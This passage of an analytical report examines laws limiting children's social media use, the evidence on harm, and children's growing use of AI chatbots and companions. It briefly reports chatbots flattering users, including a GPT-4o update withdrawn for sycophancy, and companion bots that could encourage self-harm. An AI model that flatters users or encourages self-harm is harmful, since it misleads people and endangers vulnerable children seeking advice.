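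Meta's argument is stronger. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that a platform can exercise its own speech rights by choosing and arranging other people's posts. That protects a recommendation feed better than autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content. The companies also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Georgia judges had rejected that defence for a limit on targeted advertising because it governed the platforms' own conduct.

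### Australia's High Court

Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech. Its High Court recognised a narrower *implied freedom of political communication* in 1992, according to UTS (2025), a University of Technology Sydney commentary. A law may burden that freedom if it has a legitimate purpose and is a proportionate way to achieve it. This test is closer to the Canadian court's in *Irwin Toy* than to the American levels of review.

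Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, have challenged the minimum age of 16 on this ground. According to ABC News, two 15-year-olds withdrew from the group's case because of concerns that they might have to pay the government's legal costs if they lost. As in Ohio, that left organisations to argue for children's rights.

At the hearing on 3 and 4 November 2026, Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, called social media the most important means of communication in the modern world, much as Kennedy had. According to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026), he also argued that the law failed to achieve its aim because children could still see a great deal without an account, and that the government should have regulated harmful features.

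In its written case, the government accepted that the law limits young people's political discussion but argued that the limit was proportionate (Sinha, 2026, *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*). In court its lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, called the burden "indirect and modest", partly because children can still view some content without an account. The other side drew the opposite conclusion from this gap in the law.

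The judges also heard that most under-16s were still using the platforms. Lloyd said it was unclear whether the age checks were weak or the companies had failed to use them properly, but that the law would help to protect children either way, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026). Established use can also threaten a law when friends draw each other back onto a platform, because a challenger can cite their continued use as evidence that the law doesn't work. The High Court of Australia's public record of the case, *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*, listed no judgment by early December.

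### Whether an early rule would have faced a different test

Courts gave film much weaker protection when it was a new medium. In 1913 Ohio set up a board to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1915, reasoning that showing films was a business, not speech. In 1952, when films had been popular for decades, the Court reversed itself and gave them First Amendment protection.

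States can no longer expect courts to review a law more leniently because the medium is new. In the video games case, the Court held that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. A law passed in an app's first month would therefore face the same levels of review as a law about Instagram.

Broadcasting is the main exception, and it gives some support for regulating early. Congress has licensed broadcasters since 1927. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to penalise an indecent afternoon radio programme, partly because broadcasting was everywhere and reached children too young to read. In 1997 the Court refused to give the government similar latitude over the internet, partly because the internet had no comparable history of government supervision. But it also said that websites, unlike broadcast frequencies, are not scarce, and that people seldom come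 across them by accident. Licensing websites early would not have changed either fact, and would probably have been unconstitutional.

An early law gives later legislators wording to borrow. Ohio's list of signs that a site appeals to children closely follows the FTC's COPPA rule, and the state cited the similarity when NetChoice called the list vague. Clay was not persuaded, because copying a federal rule does not make its words clearer.

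The timing of a rule matters mainly because it affects the evidence available to defend it. Before a platform is popular, an age limit keeps children from less speech, because few people are on the platform yet. But the state also has little proof of harm, which it needs most under strict scrutiny. In 2004, for example, nobody could have cited the effects of Facebook's spread through colleges. Once a platform is popular, the evidence is better but the burden on speech is heavier. So far American judges have given more weight to the evidence, which is why laws passed after teenagers had joined the platforms have survived, while the internet laws of the 1990s did not.

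The wording of an early rule matters more than its date. A rule that applies regardless of content, such as a limit on autoplay, requires less evidence than one that targets particular content, so a legislature can defend it in court sooner. A rule for one product also affects fewer adults than a rule for every social network.

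## How widespread use creates demand for rules

When a medium is widely used, companies have revenue to defend and children have habits they want to keep, but governments can also have a reason to act. As the medium spreads, more families run into its harms, and researchers, journalists and lawyers have more cases to examine. If only one mother keeps her daughter off Instagram, the girl is cut off from her classmates, so a rule for everybody would help the mother more than a firmer rule at home. Once enough parents face this problem, politicians can win votes by offering such a rule. If this account is right, near-universal use makes a strict law easier to pass but harder to enforce.

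### Support in Australia

Australia fits this pattern well. Medianet reported that 95% of 13- to 15-year-olds had used at least one of eight social media services since January 2024. Later in 2024, according to NZ Herald, parent-run campaigns persuaded both major parties to back a higher, enforceable age limit. Social Research Centre's *Australians support minimum age for social media but acknowledge challenges* (2025) put support for a minimum age at 88%. When the minimum-age law took effect, Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* (2025) reported that 79% of adults backed it, including 72% of those aged 18 to 24, most of whom had used these platforms as teenagers.

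Parents of the children affected were less supportive. eSafety found that 68.6% of parents of 10- to 15-year-olds supported the law just before it started and 68.1% three months later, while opposition fell from 23.1% to 21.1%. The three surveys asked different questions, but lower support among these parents makes sense because the law directly affects their families.

The same survey suggests that pressure from other families explains only part of the support for the law. Before the law began, 27.7% of parents worried that their child would be left out if they did not do as other parents did. Even if all of these parents supported the law, they would make up only about 40% of its supporters. A law can also help parents set limits for their own children regardless of what other families allow, and a larger group, 54.2%, said the law made them feel supported as a parent.

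Support held steady even though most children were still on the platforms. But the law had not yet caused families much trouble. Before it began, 43.8% of children expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, only 19.9% said it had, and 65.4% reported no effect at all. If platforms start closing accounts reliably, more parents will have an unhappy teenager at home, and their support may weaken. South Korea's gaming curfew lasted ten years, but it ended within months of a dispute over one popular game.

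Earlier rules also seem to have shaped what families think is normal. On average, children said the right age for a social media account was 13.6, close to the minimum of 13 that platforms had used for years. Their parents said about 15 on average, with a median of 16, the new legal age. eSafety did not ask this question before the law, so it is unclear whether the law changed parents' views or reflected views they already held.

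### The spread of minimum-age laws

The number of countries that have followed Australia depends on the definition. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) cites a tally by the news agency AFP of more than 20 countries that had taken steps by mid-September, seven of which had measures in place or ready to start. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) uses a broader definition and counts more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions. Only 11 had passed or implemented national restrictions by October: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Vietnam. Some of these restrictions are not bans.

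| Place | Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| Brazil | Accounts of under-16s linked to a parent's | In force since March 2026 |
| Malaysia | No accounts under 16, with government ID checks | Postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| Greece | No access under 15 | Planned for January 2027 |
| Britain | No access under 16 to apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | Expected in 2027 |
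| United Arab Emirates | No access under 15 | Expected around August 2027 |
| Sweden | No access under 15 | A commission proposed it for early 2028 |
| European Union | No access under 13, supervised access until 15 | Proposed in September 2026 |

ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reported the plan in June. Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026) reported that British ministers kept the plan after Australia's eSafety published discouraging results in August. An Australian minister, Andrew Leigh, defended his country's law by comparing it with the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers also break.

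Widespread use alone cannot explain why so many governments moved at once. Most teenagers in rich countries were already using social media a decade or more before Australia acted, yet most of the other laws and proposals date from the two years after it did. By then, governments had Australia's example to copy and a popular argument for a minimum age of 16, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt had made in a best-selling book.

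Widespread use does not always produce demand for a ban. Perrino finds that more governments are interested in rules for safer design than in excluding children, and lists Estonia, Mexico and South Africa among the countries that have ruled out or oppose a full ban. The EU's proposal would ban outright only children under 13, so for most platforms it would make the age limit in their existing terms of service law. It would also override national plans for higher age limits. Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to carry out the ID checks.

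### School phone bans

Demand led to rules faster in schools. France banned phones in primary and middle schools in 2018. Florida became the first American state to restrict them by law in 2023, and more than half of the states had some restriction by the end of 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counted 79 education systems with national restrictions at the end of 2024, about 40% of the total.

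Children had been carrying phones to school for years, and many parents liked being able to reach them. But a school phone ban is easier to enforce than an age limit. A teacher can see a phone, nobody has to prove their age, and the rule applies to the whole class, so no child is left out for being the only one without a phone.

The measured benefits of school phone bans are modest and uneven. The economists Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared schools in four English cities that had banned phones at different times. After a ban, test scores at age 16 rose by about 6% of a standard deviation overall and about 14% among the lowest-achieving quarter of pupils, but the best pupils gained nothing. Swedish economists who repeated the study in Sweden found no effect. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found less bullying after bans, and about 60% fewer visits by girls to specialists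 for psychological problems.

Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) found no such gain in well-being among 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools with stricter phone rules used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but no less over the whole week. The study compared different schools at one time, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. Still, the result fits what happened with gaming curfews, where children moved much of their screen time elsewhere.

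The economists David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied the first two years of a cellphone ban in a large Florida school district. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. Test scores improved in the second year. This is roughly what the habit model predicts for a rule introduced after habits have formed.

### The dispute over harm

Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that smartphones and social media displaced a childhood of play between about 2010 and 2015, when depression among American teenagers began to climb steeply. He attributes the rise to lost time with friends, lost sleep, broken attention and addiction. Because he thinks families struggle to limit phones when others don't, he proposes rules for whole communities, including no smartphone before high school, no social media before 16 and no phones at school.

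Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, answered in a *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of studies had found no association, a small one or mixed results. She wrote that when researchers followed teenagers over time, those who were already struggling tended to use social media more later. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

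The two sides also disagree about how large the association is. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) calculated from three large surveys that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. This share is the square of the correlation, which is therefore about 0.06. Haidt and another psychologist, Jean Twenge, reply that this average combines Instagram with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. That share is several times larger but still small, and a correlation cannot show whether social media use lowers well-being or low well-being leads to more use.

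Experiments are better evidence of cause. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect on mental health that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed day-long experiments with others lasting several weeks. People who give up an app for a day may only experience withdrawal, and the longer experiments tended to find some improvement. The small gain among adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks supports them on this point.

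Haidt's best argument against such experiments is that taking one student off Instagram leaves her friends on it, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if they all left. The network effects in the TikTok study make this plausible. But the same argument makes his larger claim very hard to test without changing a whole community's habits. Australia's law might have tested it, but children's use had hardly fallen after three months. eSafety's finding of no change in their sleep, self-esteem, well-being or distress is therefore weak evidence about how social media affects them.

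Heavy use probably harms some teenagers, and cutting back probably helps a little on average, but nobody has shown that social media caused most of the rise in depression. American regulators cited similar uncertainty about television commercials in 1974 and 1981 as a reason for not making a rule. Australian legislators went ahead with one in 2024 while the evidence was still in dispute. Most of the public supported them, whereas the FTC had failed to convince people that its plan for television would help parents rather than replace them. This is the best evidence that widespread use helped to cause regulation, because parents who had watched their own children for years asked for a rule without waiting for the research to be settled.

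### Verdicts and settlements

Lawsuits have also added to the pressure. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The next day a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google's YouTube for the depression and anxiety of a young woman, known in court as Kaley, who had used their services compulsively as a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the $6 million was half compensation and half punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's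 appeal in July.

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether two companies' negligence had harmed one person. They could be right about her even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. Meta's reply that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" is a fair point about averages but does not rebut a finding about one person. One juror said the jury had also wanted to send the companies a message, which is a reason to treat the verdict as a sign of public feeling as well as a finding of fact.

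In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child safety claims by dozens of states, Net Influencer reported. Another Los Angeles trial, on the claims of two teenagers from Mississippi and Illinois, was due to open in early November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial date, Meta a few days before, and Snap that Monday. The terms are confidential. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and long-standing critic of Snap, thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal.

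Those documents matter to legislators. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawsuits and leaks made public the companies' own research, in which they recognised that features such as infinite scroll keep people on a service and studied the harm to younger users. Regulators rarely get such evidence about a new product, because a company must first study its young users, and then enough of them must be harmed for somebody to sue. Even then, confidential settlements keep some of it hidden.

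### California's AB 1709

California passed AB 1709, its law on addictive features, a week after Meta's settlement with the states. From January 2027, the law will bar platforms from offering under-16s infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. It also creates a commission to advise on how to carry it out. Meta had accepted similar changes in the settlement, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), but still sued to block the law.

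According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill followed Australia by barring under-16s from creating or keeping accounts and requiring platforms to verify ages. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says it worked with lawmakers to amend the bill so that teenagers could stay in online social spaces. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, said parents were asking legislators to step in.

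Children's established use of social media helped justify the bill but also limited it. The committee justified the bill by noting that many young people know social media is bad for them but feel unable to quit. The amendment then let those same users stay. First Amendment concerns may also have encouraged the change, since a ban on accounts restricts more speech than a ban on features.

The EFF, the digital rights group that also opposes COPPA's new knowledge test, argued that the amended bill was still a ban, because a platform can keep a 15-year-old's account only by removing these features. How far that is true will vary by service. YouTube would still have search and the channels a teenager follows, but TikTok is built around a personalised feed, so it would have to offer something quite different or exclude under-16s.

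In August a federal judge rejected claims similar to those in the companies' lawsuits, in a case about an earlier California law, and held that the addictive design of feeds was not protected speech, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. EPIC had filed a brief supporting the state in that case.

### How long the rules took

For four media in the United States, the table shows the time between when about half of the relevant children or households had the medium and when a national or state rule took effect.

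| Medium | Widespread use | First binding rule in force | Lag | Lag on other reasonable dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | 1954: more than half of homes had a set | 1992: federal limits on commercial time | 38 years | About 30 years, counting from the first campaigns designed for children |
| Children's websites | 2001: 65% of 10- to 13-year-olds online | 2000: COPPA | None; the rule came a year earlier | Slightly longer head start, counting from COPPA's passage in 1998 |
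| Social media | 2006: 55% of online teenagers used a social network | 2025: Tennessee's parental-consent law | 19 years | 9 years, counting California's 2015 law on deleting posts |
| AI companions | 2025: 52% of teenagers used one at least a few times a month | 2025: New York's safety rules | Under a year | 3 years, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 |

The starting dates come from Nielsen's estimates of television ownership and from surveys by the Commerce Department, Pew and Common Sense Media. Each source counts something different. A home with a television in 1954 did not necessarily have a child watching commercials, and many teenagers had probably tried an AI companion before anyone surveyed them about it.

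The rules are also hard to compare. Tennessee's law controls who may have an account, while New York's requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are talking to a machine. American broadcasters followed voluntary limits on children's advertising for most of the 1970s and early 1980s, so much of the later rule was already in practice for part of television's 38 years. COPPA already covered the data of children under 13 when the first large social networks appeared. Judges blocked several state social media laws passed in 2023 and 2024, which added a year or two to the lag for social media.

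AI companions spread faster than television and had a rule much sooner. If established use mainly delayed rules, the media that children took up fastest should have the longest lags, because habits and companies would have become established before legislators acted. Established use also does not seem necessary to produce rules, since COPPA was passed before children's use of the web was well established. Four cases with such different rules cannot settle the matter, but they do not fit a simple explanation in either direction.

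COPPA came early partly because it did not depend on proof of psychological harm. FTC staff could visit a website and record what information it requested from children. Most companies could comply cheaply by turning children away. Advertising limits and social media rules, however, cut into revenue from children who were already watching or using the service, and officials had to argue about psychological effects.

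American politicians wanted rules for social networks from the start. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies block children's access to the networks. The Senate never voted on the bill. In 2008 MySpace, then the largest American network, reached an agreement with 49 state attorneys general that led to a task force on age checks. The task force reported that no single technology would solve the problem, and that children were more likely to be bullied by each other than approached by adult predators, the danger that had most alarmed the politicians. This early demand was mainly about protecting children from strangers. Demand for limits on feeds and autoplay came later, after the companies had built those features and children had spent years using them.

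This history complicates the regret legislators now express. Richard Blumenthal helped negotiate the MySpace agreement as Connecticut's attorney general. As a senator, he opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before its risks became real. Dick Durbin, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told a January 2024 hearing on child safety that Congress needed to look in the mirror.

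Senators risk little by making such remarks, and they treat acting late as the only mistake. But the regret seems to have had some effect, since legislators who often cite social media as a warning have moved much faster on AI companions. COPPA is a better warning for them, because Congress passed it early and its knowledge test still weakened it.

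## Which habits children are forming with AI chatbots, and how hard they would be to change

Children have taken up AI chatbots at least as fast as they took up social media. In the United States, 73% of online teenagers used a social network by 2009, six years after MySpace launched. Less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, 70% of 13- to 18-year-olds had tried a generative AI tool. These figures, from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), come from surveys that defined use differently, so the comparison is rough.

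A habit that children adopt quickly can still be easy to change. Most surveys count as users both a boy who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis and a girl who tells a chatbot every night what she tells nobody else. The boy could go back to his textbook next week without much regret, but the girl would lose more by stopping.

### How many children use chatbots

In March 2026 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, and 86% said they used or interacted with AI. The survey's definition of AI included the summaries at the top of search results, which a child can read without meaning to. A smaller share, 67%, used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and this share rose with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. About a quarter of the children used some form of AI every day.

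A later survey of 1,211 children by the same organisation found lower use among the youngest. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including 36% of 9-year-olds. Use was probably lower because this survey was about free time, and some children use chatbots only for homework. Those who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it that day.

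The highest figure comes from a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which 90% said they had used a chatbot (reported in NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

The broadest international figures come from an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Only 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Many respondents were adults, so these figures are weaker evidence about children than the American surveys are.

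Companionship is the hardest use to count. Legislators and journalists have repeated the headline figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) ever since it came out. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from California's association of school boards (CSBA), says that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. But in the same survey, 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships, which is still a large share but less than half of the 72%, and 46% thought of them as tools or programs.

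### Homework, advice, company and belief

Common Sense Media's March survey is the most useful for separating these habits, because Common Sense Media asked how often children used AI for each purpose and whom they would turn to first. The first two columns below are shares of the children who use AI, and the last is a share of all children.

| Purpose | Ever | At least weekly | Would ask a chatbot first |
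|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 89% | 50% | No figure |
| Schoolwork or homework | 85% | 48% | 23% |
| Questions about health or body | 57% | 18% | 12% |
| Decisions about the future | 49% | 15% | 5% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% | 15% | No figure |
| Feelings or personal problems | 37% | 13% | 5% |

Homework is the most regular serious use of chatbots, and it grows with age. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 38% would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking any person, compared with 14% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Of the children who use AI, 44% do so on a school computer or tablet. Children who find it hard to concentrate on assignments are more likely than others to use AI for schoolwork weekly (56% against 45%), so taking it away would most affect pupils who already struggle.

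Asking chatbots for advice on feelings is less common but growing quickly. In a RAND survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, taken in November 2025, 19.2% said they had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 43% did so at least monthly, which is about 8% of the age group.

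*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice thought it at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers suspect that this partly reflects chatbots' tendency to flatter. The habit is more common among young adults than among children. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of asking a chatbot were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14.

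The JED Foundation's figure looks very different. Nearly two-thirds of the pupils in its sample used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category could include a boy asking ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin his grades. RAND's question is narrower, so its figure is the safer guide to how many young people seek emotional help from chatbots.

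In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people who did use AI for company were more likely to rate the companionship as middling than as good or bad. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or followed from it. Among American children, Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI rarely or never.

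Treating the chatbot as a person is a separate habit, since a child can do it even while asking about fractions. In the March survey, 11% of AI users agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it. Of all the children surveyed, 40% believed that AI is responsible for what it says, and only 32% knew that it is not. About a third of the teenagers in the 2025 survey found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends. These beliefs probably matter most for whether children take bad advice, and they could last even if children used chatbots less.

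### Money and lobbying

Children's television and social media both made their money by showing advertisements to children. Chatbot companies earn most of theirs from subscriptions and business customers, and children mostly use the free versions. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT but would not show them to users it knew or predicted were under 18. Character.AI, the largest service built around companion characters, said in 2025 that fewer than a tenth of its users gave an age under 18. Some children enter false birthdates, so the real share was probably higher.

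The main chatbot companies do not publish what they earn from minors, so outsiders cannot measure exactly how much these companies depend on that revenue. They seem to depend on it much less than social media platforms do, which earn billions of dollars from advertising to American minors. Character.AI ended its main service for under-18s before any law required it to, and *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's restrictions on minors' use of its AI among similar decisions. These decisions would have been harder for companies that needed the money.

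The companies do have a longer-term interest in children. A pupil who learns to write essays with one company's chatbot may become its paying customer at 20. Google opened Gemini to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage. If chatbots come to rely on advertising as television did, that interest will become more immediate. A rule against advertising to minors would cost companies least if it were adopted while they earn little from it.

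AI companies have so far lobbied mainly on general AI rules, especially to replace state laws with a single national standard. Even opponents of state regulation tend to accept state rules on children's chatbots. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, called for a national framework that would leave state child-safety protections in place.

The industry still opposes some children's bills. In 2025 technology trade groups fought a California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might amount to a complete ban on minors' use. In January 2026, however, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, which had supported the bill, in proposing a ballot measure on children's AI safety. The cereal companies never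 offered to write a rule with Action for Children's Television. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid something stricter, as American broadcasters did with their 1974 code, but a company that helps write a rule is easier to regulate than one that denies that any is needed.

### The age of 13 again

Chatbot companies copied their minimum age from social media companies, which had copied it from COPPA. ChatGPT's terms set the minimum at 13 and require a parent's permission for users under 18. Character.AI's minimum is also 13, or 16 in Europe. Anthropic's Claude and the companion app Replika, however, require users to be adults.

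The minimum age works no better than it did for Facebook, as the 36% figure for 9-year-olds shows. Children could easily sign up for Character.AI with a false age, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service. Sometimes they don't need to lie, because people can use ChatGPT without an account and search engines show AI answers to everybody. A rule about accounts would not cover these children, just as Australia's law does not cover those who watch YouTube without logging in.

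Children tell chatbots a great deal, which gives chatbot companies an advantage that Facebook lacked in 2011. A user's request for help with her sixth-grade fractions is better evidence of her age than a birthdate typed at sign-up. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their activity, and it gives those it judges to be under 18 a more restricted version. The practice of trusting self-declared ages is therefore less fixed for chatbots than it was for social networks, though estimating ages this way means analysing what children write in private.

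### Attachment without friends

If children used chatbots out of strong personal habit, many would dread giving them up. In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked children who use AI how hard it would be to stop for a month.

| How often the child uses AI | Very or somewhat hard to stop for a month |
|---|---|
| Daily | 42% |
| Weekly | 18% |
| Monthly | 6% |
| Less than once a month | 5% |

Overall, 20% expected stopping to be hard and only 4% very hard. The pattern fits the habit model used for phones and gaming, but it would also appear if the children who like AI most used it most. These expectations are a weak measure of how hard stopping would be, since the surveyors did not ask anyone to stop.

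Children also seem to like chatbots less than older media. When the October survey asked children to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot, and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, suggests that children may see chatbots as a tool, like a word processor. Children could still depend on chatbots without enjoying them much, just as most people would struggle without a search engine even though few love using one.

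Friends should draw children back to chatbots much less than they drew Australian teenagers back to Instagram. A chatbot answers equally well whether or not a child's classmates use it, and a child who stops loses no group chat. The best evidence is RAND's finding that 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, so friends can hardly be what keeps them doing it. If a child's compliance depends little on how many others comply, even a weakly enforced rule could keep its effect on the children it stopped.

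No one seems to have surveyed teenagers on how many classmates would have to give up chatbots before they would, so this is a prediction, and a doubtful one for homework. A pupil who writes her own essays while the rest of the class uses ChatGPT may get lower marks, so she has a reason to wait until the others stop. One child in the March survey said that everyone at school used AI several times every day, and a pupil who believes that is unlikely to give it up alone.

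Peers also indirectly help keep children on services where users make the content. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes more than 10 million characters on Character.AI, nearly all created by users. A new app would need time to build such a collection, but a child can enjoy the characters without knowing the people who made them.

### Replika, 2023

Companies have several times changed or withdrawn chatbots that people had grown attached to. These cases show how people react to such a loss, though most of the users were adults.

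Replika offers each user a single AI friend or partner. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play without warning, amid pressure from regulators and concern that children could access it. Users could still talk to their companions, but many described the change as a death. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes one who compared the experience to being in love with a partner who "got a damn lobotomy". After the outcry the company partly restored the feature for paying users.

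*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) tested how unusual this grief was by asking Replika users to predict how they would feel if they lost various things. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things, so the difference was specific to mourning. Replika's users had chosen a product that promised a relationship, so the results may not apply to a teenager who mostly asks Gemini about history.

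Replika's rule was meant partly to protect children, but the people who fought it were paying adults. Rules for chatbots in general could meet similar opposition from adults, because a company that cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 35-year-old has to remove a feature for both.

### GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year, and users knew it for its warm, agreeable manner. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI reversed the change within days. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from users' menus. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic" and described GPT-4o as a friend or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

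The reversal lasted about six months. OpenAI ended developers' access to GPT-4o and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure understates the attachment, because only paying customers, a small share of ChatGPT's users, could still choose it. But it shows that most people who used GPT-4o every day in July 2025 had moved on within months, by choice or by default. This is consistent with the American estimates of how quickly phone habits fade.

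In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, one user grieved that hers were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", while others recreated a companion by giving the new model detailed instructions on style. Researchers who compared Reddit posts found milder reactions to the loss of GPT-4o than to Replika's change. One reason may be that GPT-4o's users lost a manner of speaking, while Replika's users lost an activity that the service no longer allowed.

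### Character.AI, 2025 and 2026

Character.AI is the most important case because it concerns children directly. Users talk to characters from films, games or their own imaginations, and some teenagers reported spending up to seven hours a day on it. After the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and lawsuits over this and other cases, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended the chats on 25 November. They could still use the service for structured activities such as making videos and stories.

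Gaming companies limited Korean children's playing time only after a law required it. Character.AI took about four weeks to end the main thing its young users did, and no protest led it to reverse the decision. A companion exists only on its company's servers, so the company can remove it at once, however attached the users are. Earlier research that Do and colleagues cite has shown that some children found this distressing. But the company can only act on users it knows are children, so a child who had signed up as an adult kept her characters unless the company detected her.

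Nobody seems to have followed a sample of the children who lost their chats, so it is uncertain where they went. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts about Character.AI, had a category for users moving to other services and the tools they built to help each other move. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, drew the most quotations, 9,172, from Character.AI's own forum, but it also drew 1,306 from the forum of a rival service, JanitorAI, and 174 from one called CharacterAIrunaways. These counts show that alternatives existed and that people discussed them, but not how many children moved.

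The March 2026 survey, taken four months after the change, gives a rough check on whether children moved to other companion apps. Asked which AI tool they used most often, 40% of children named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools, while no companion app reached 1%. If large numbers of children had made other companion apps their main AI, at least one should have appeared on the list. However, the survey's examples of AI did not include companion apps, so some children may not have thought to mention one. The simplest explanation is that most teenagers who used Character.AI had other things to do, and that those who still wanted someone to talk to could use ChatGPT, which was already on their phones.

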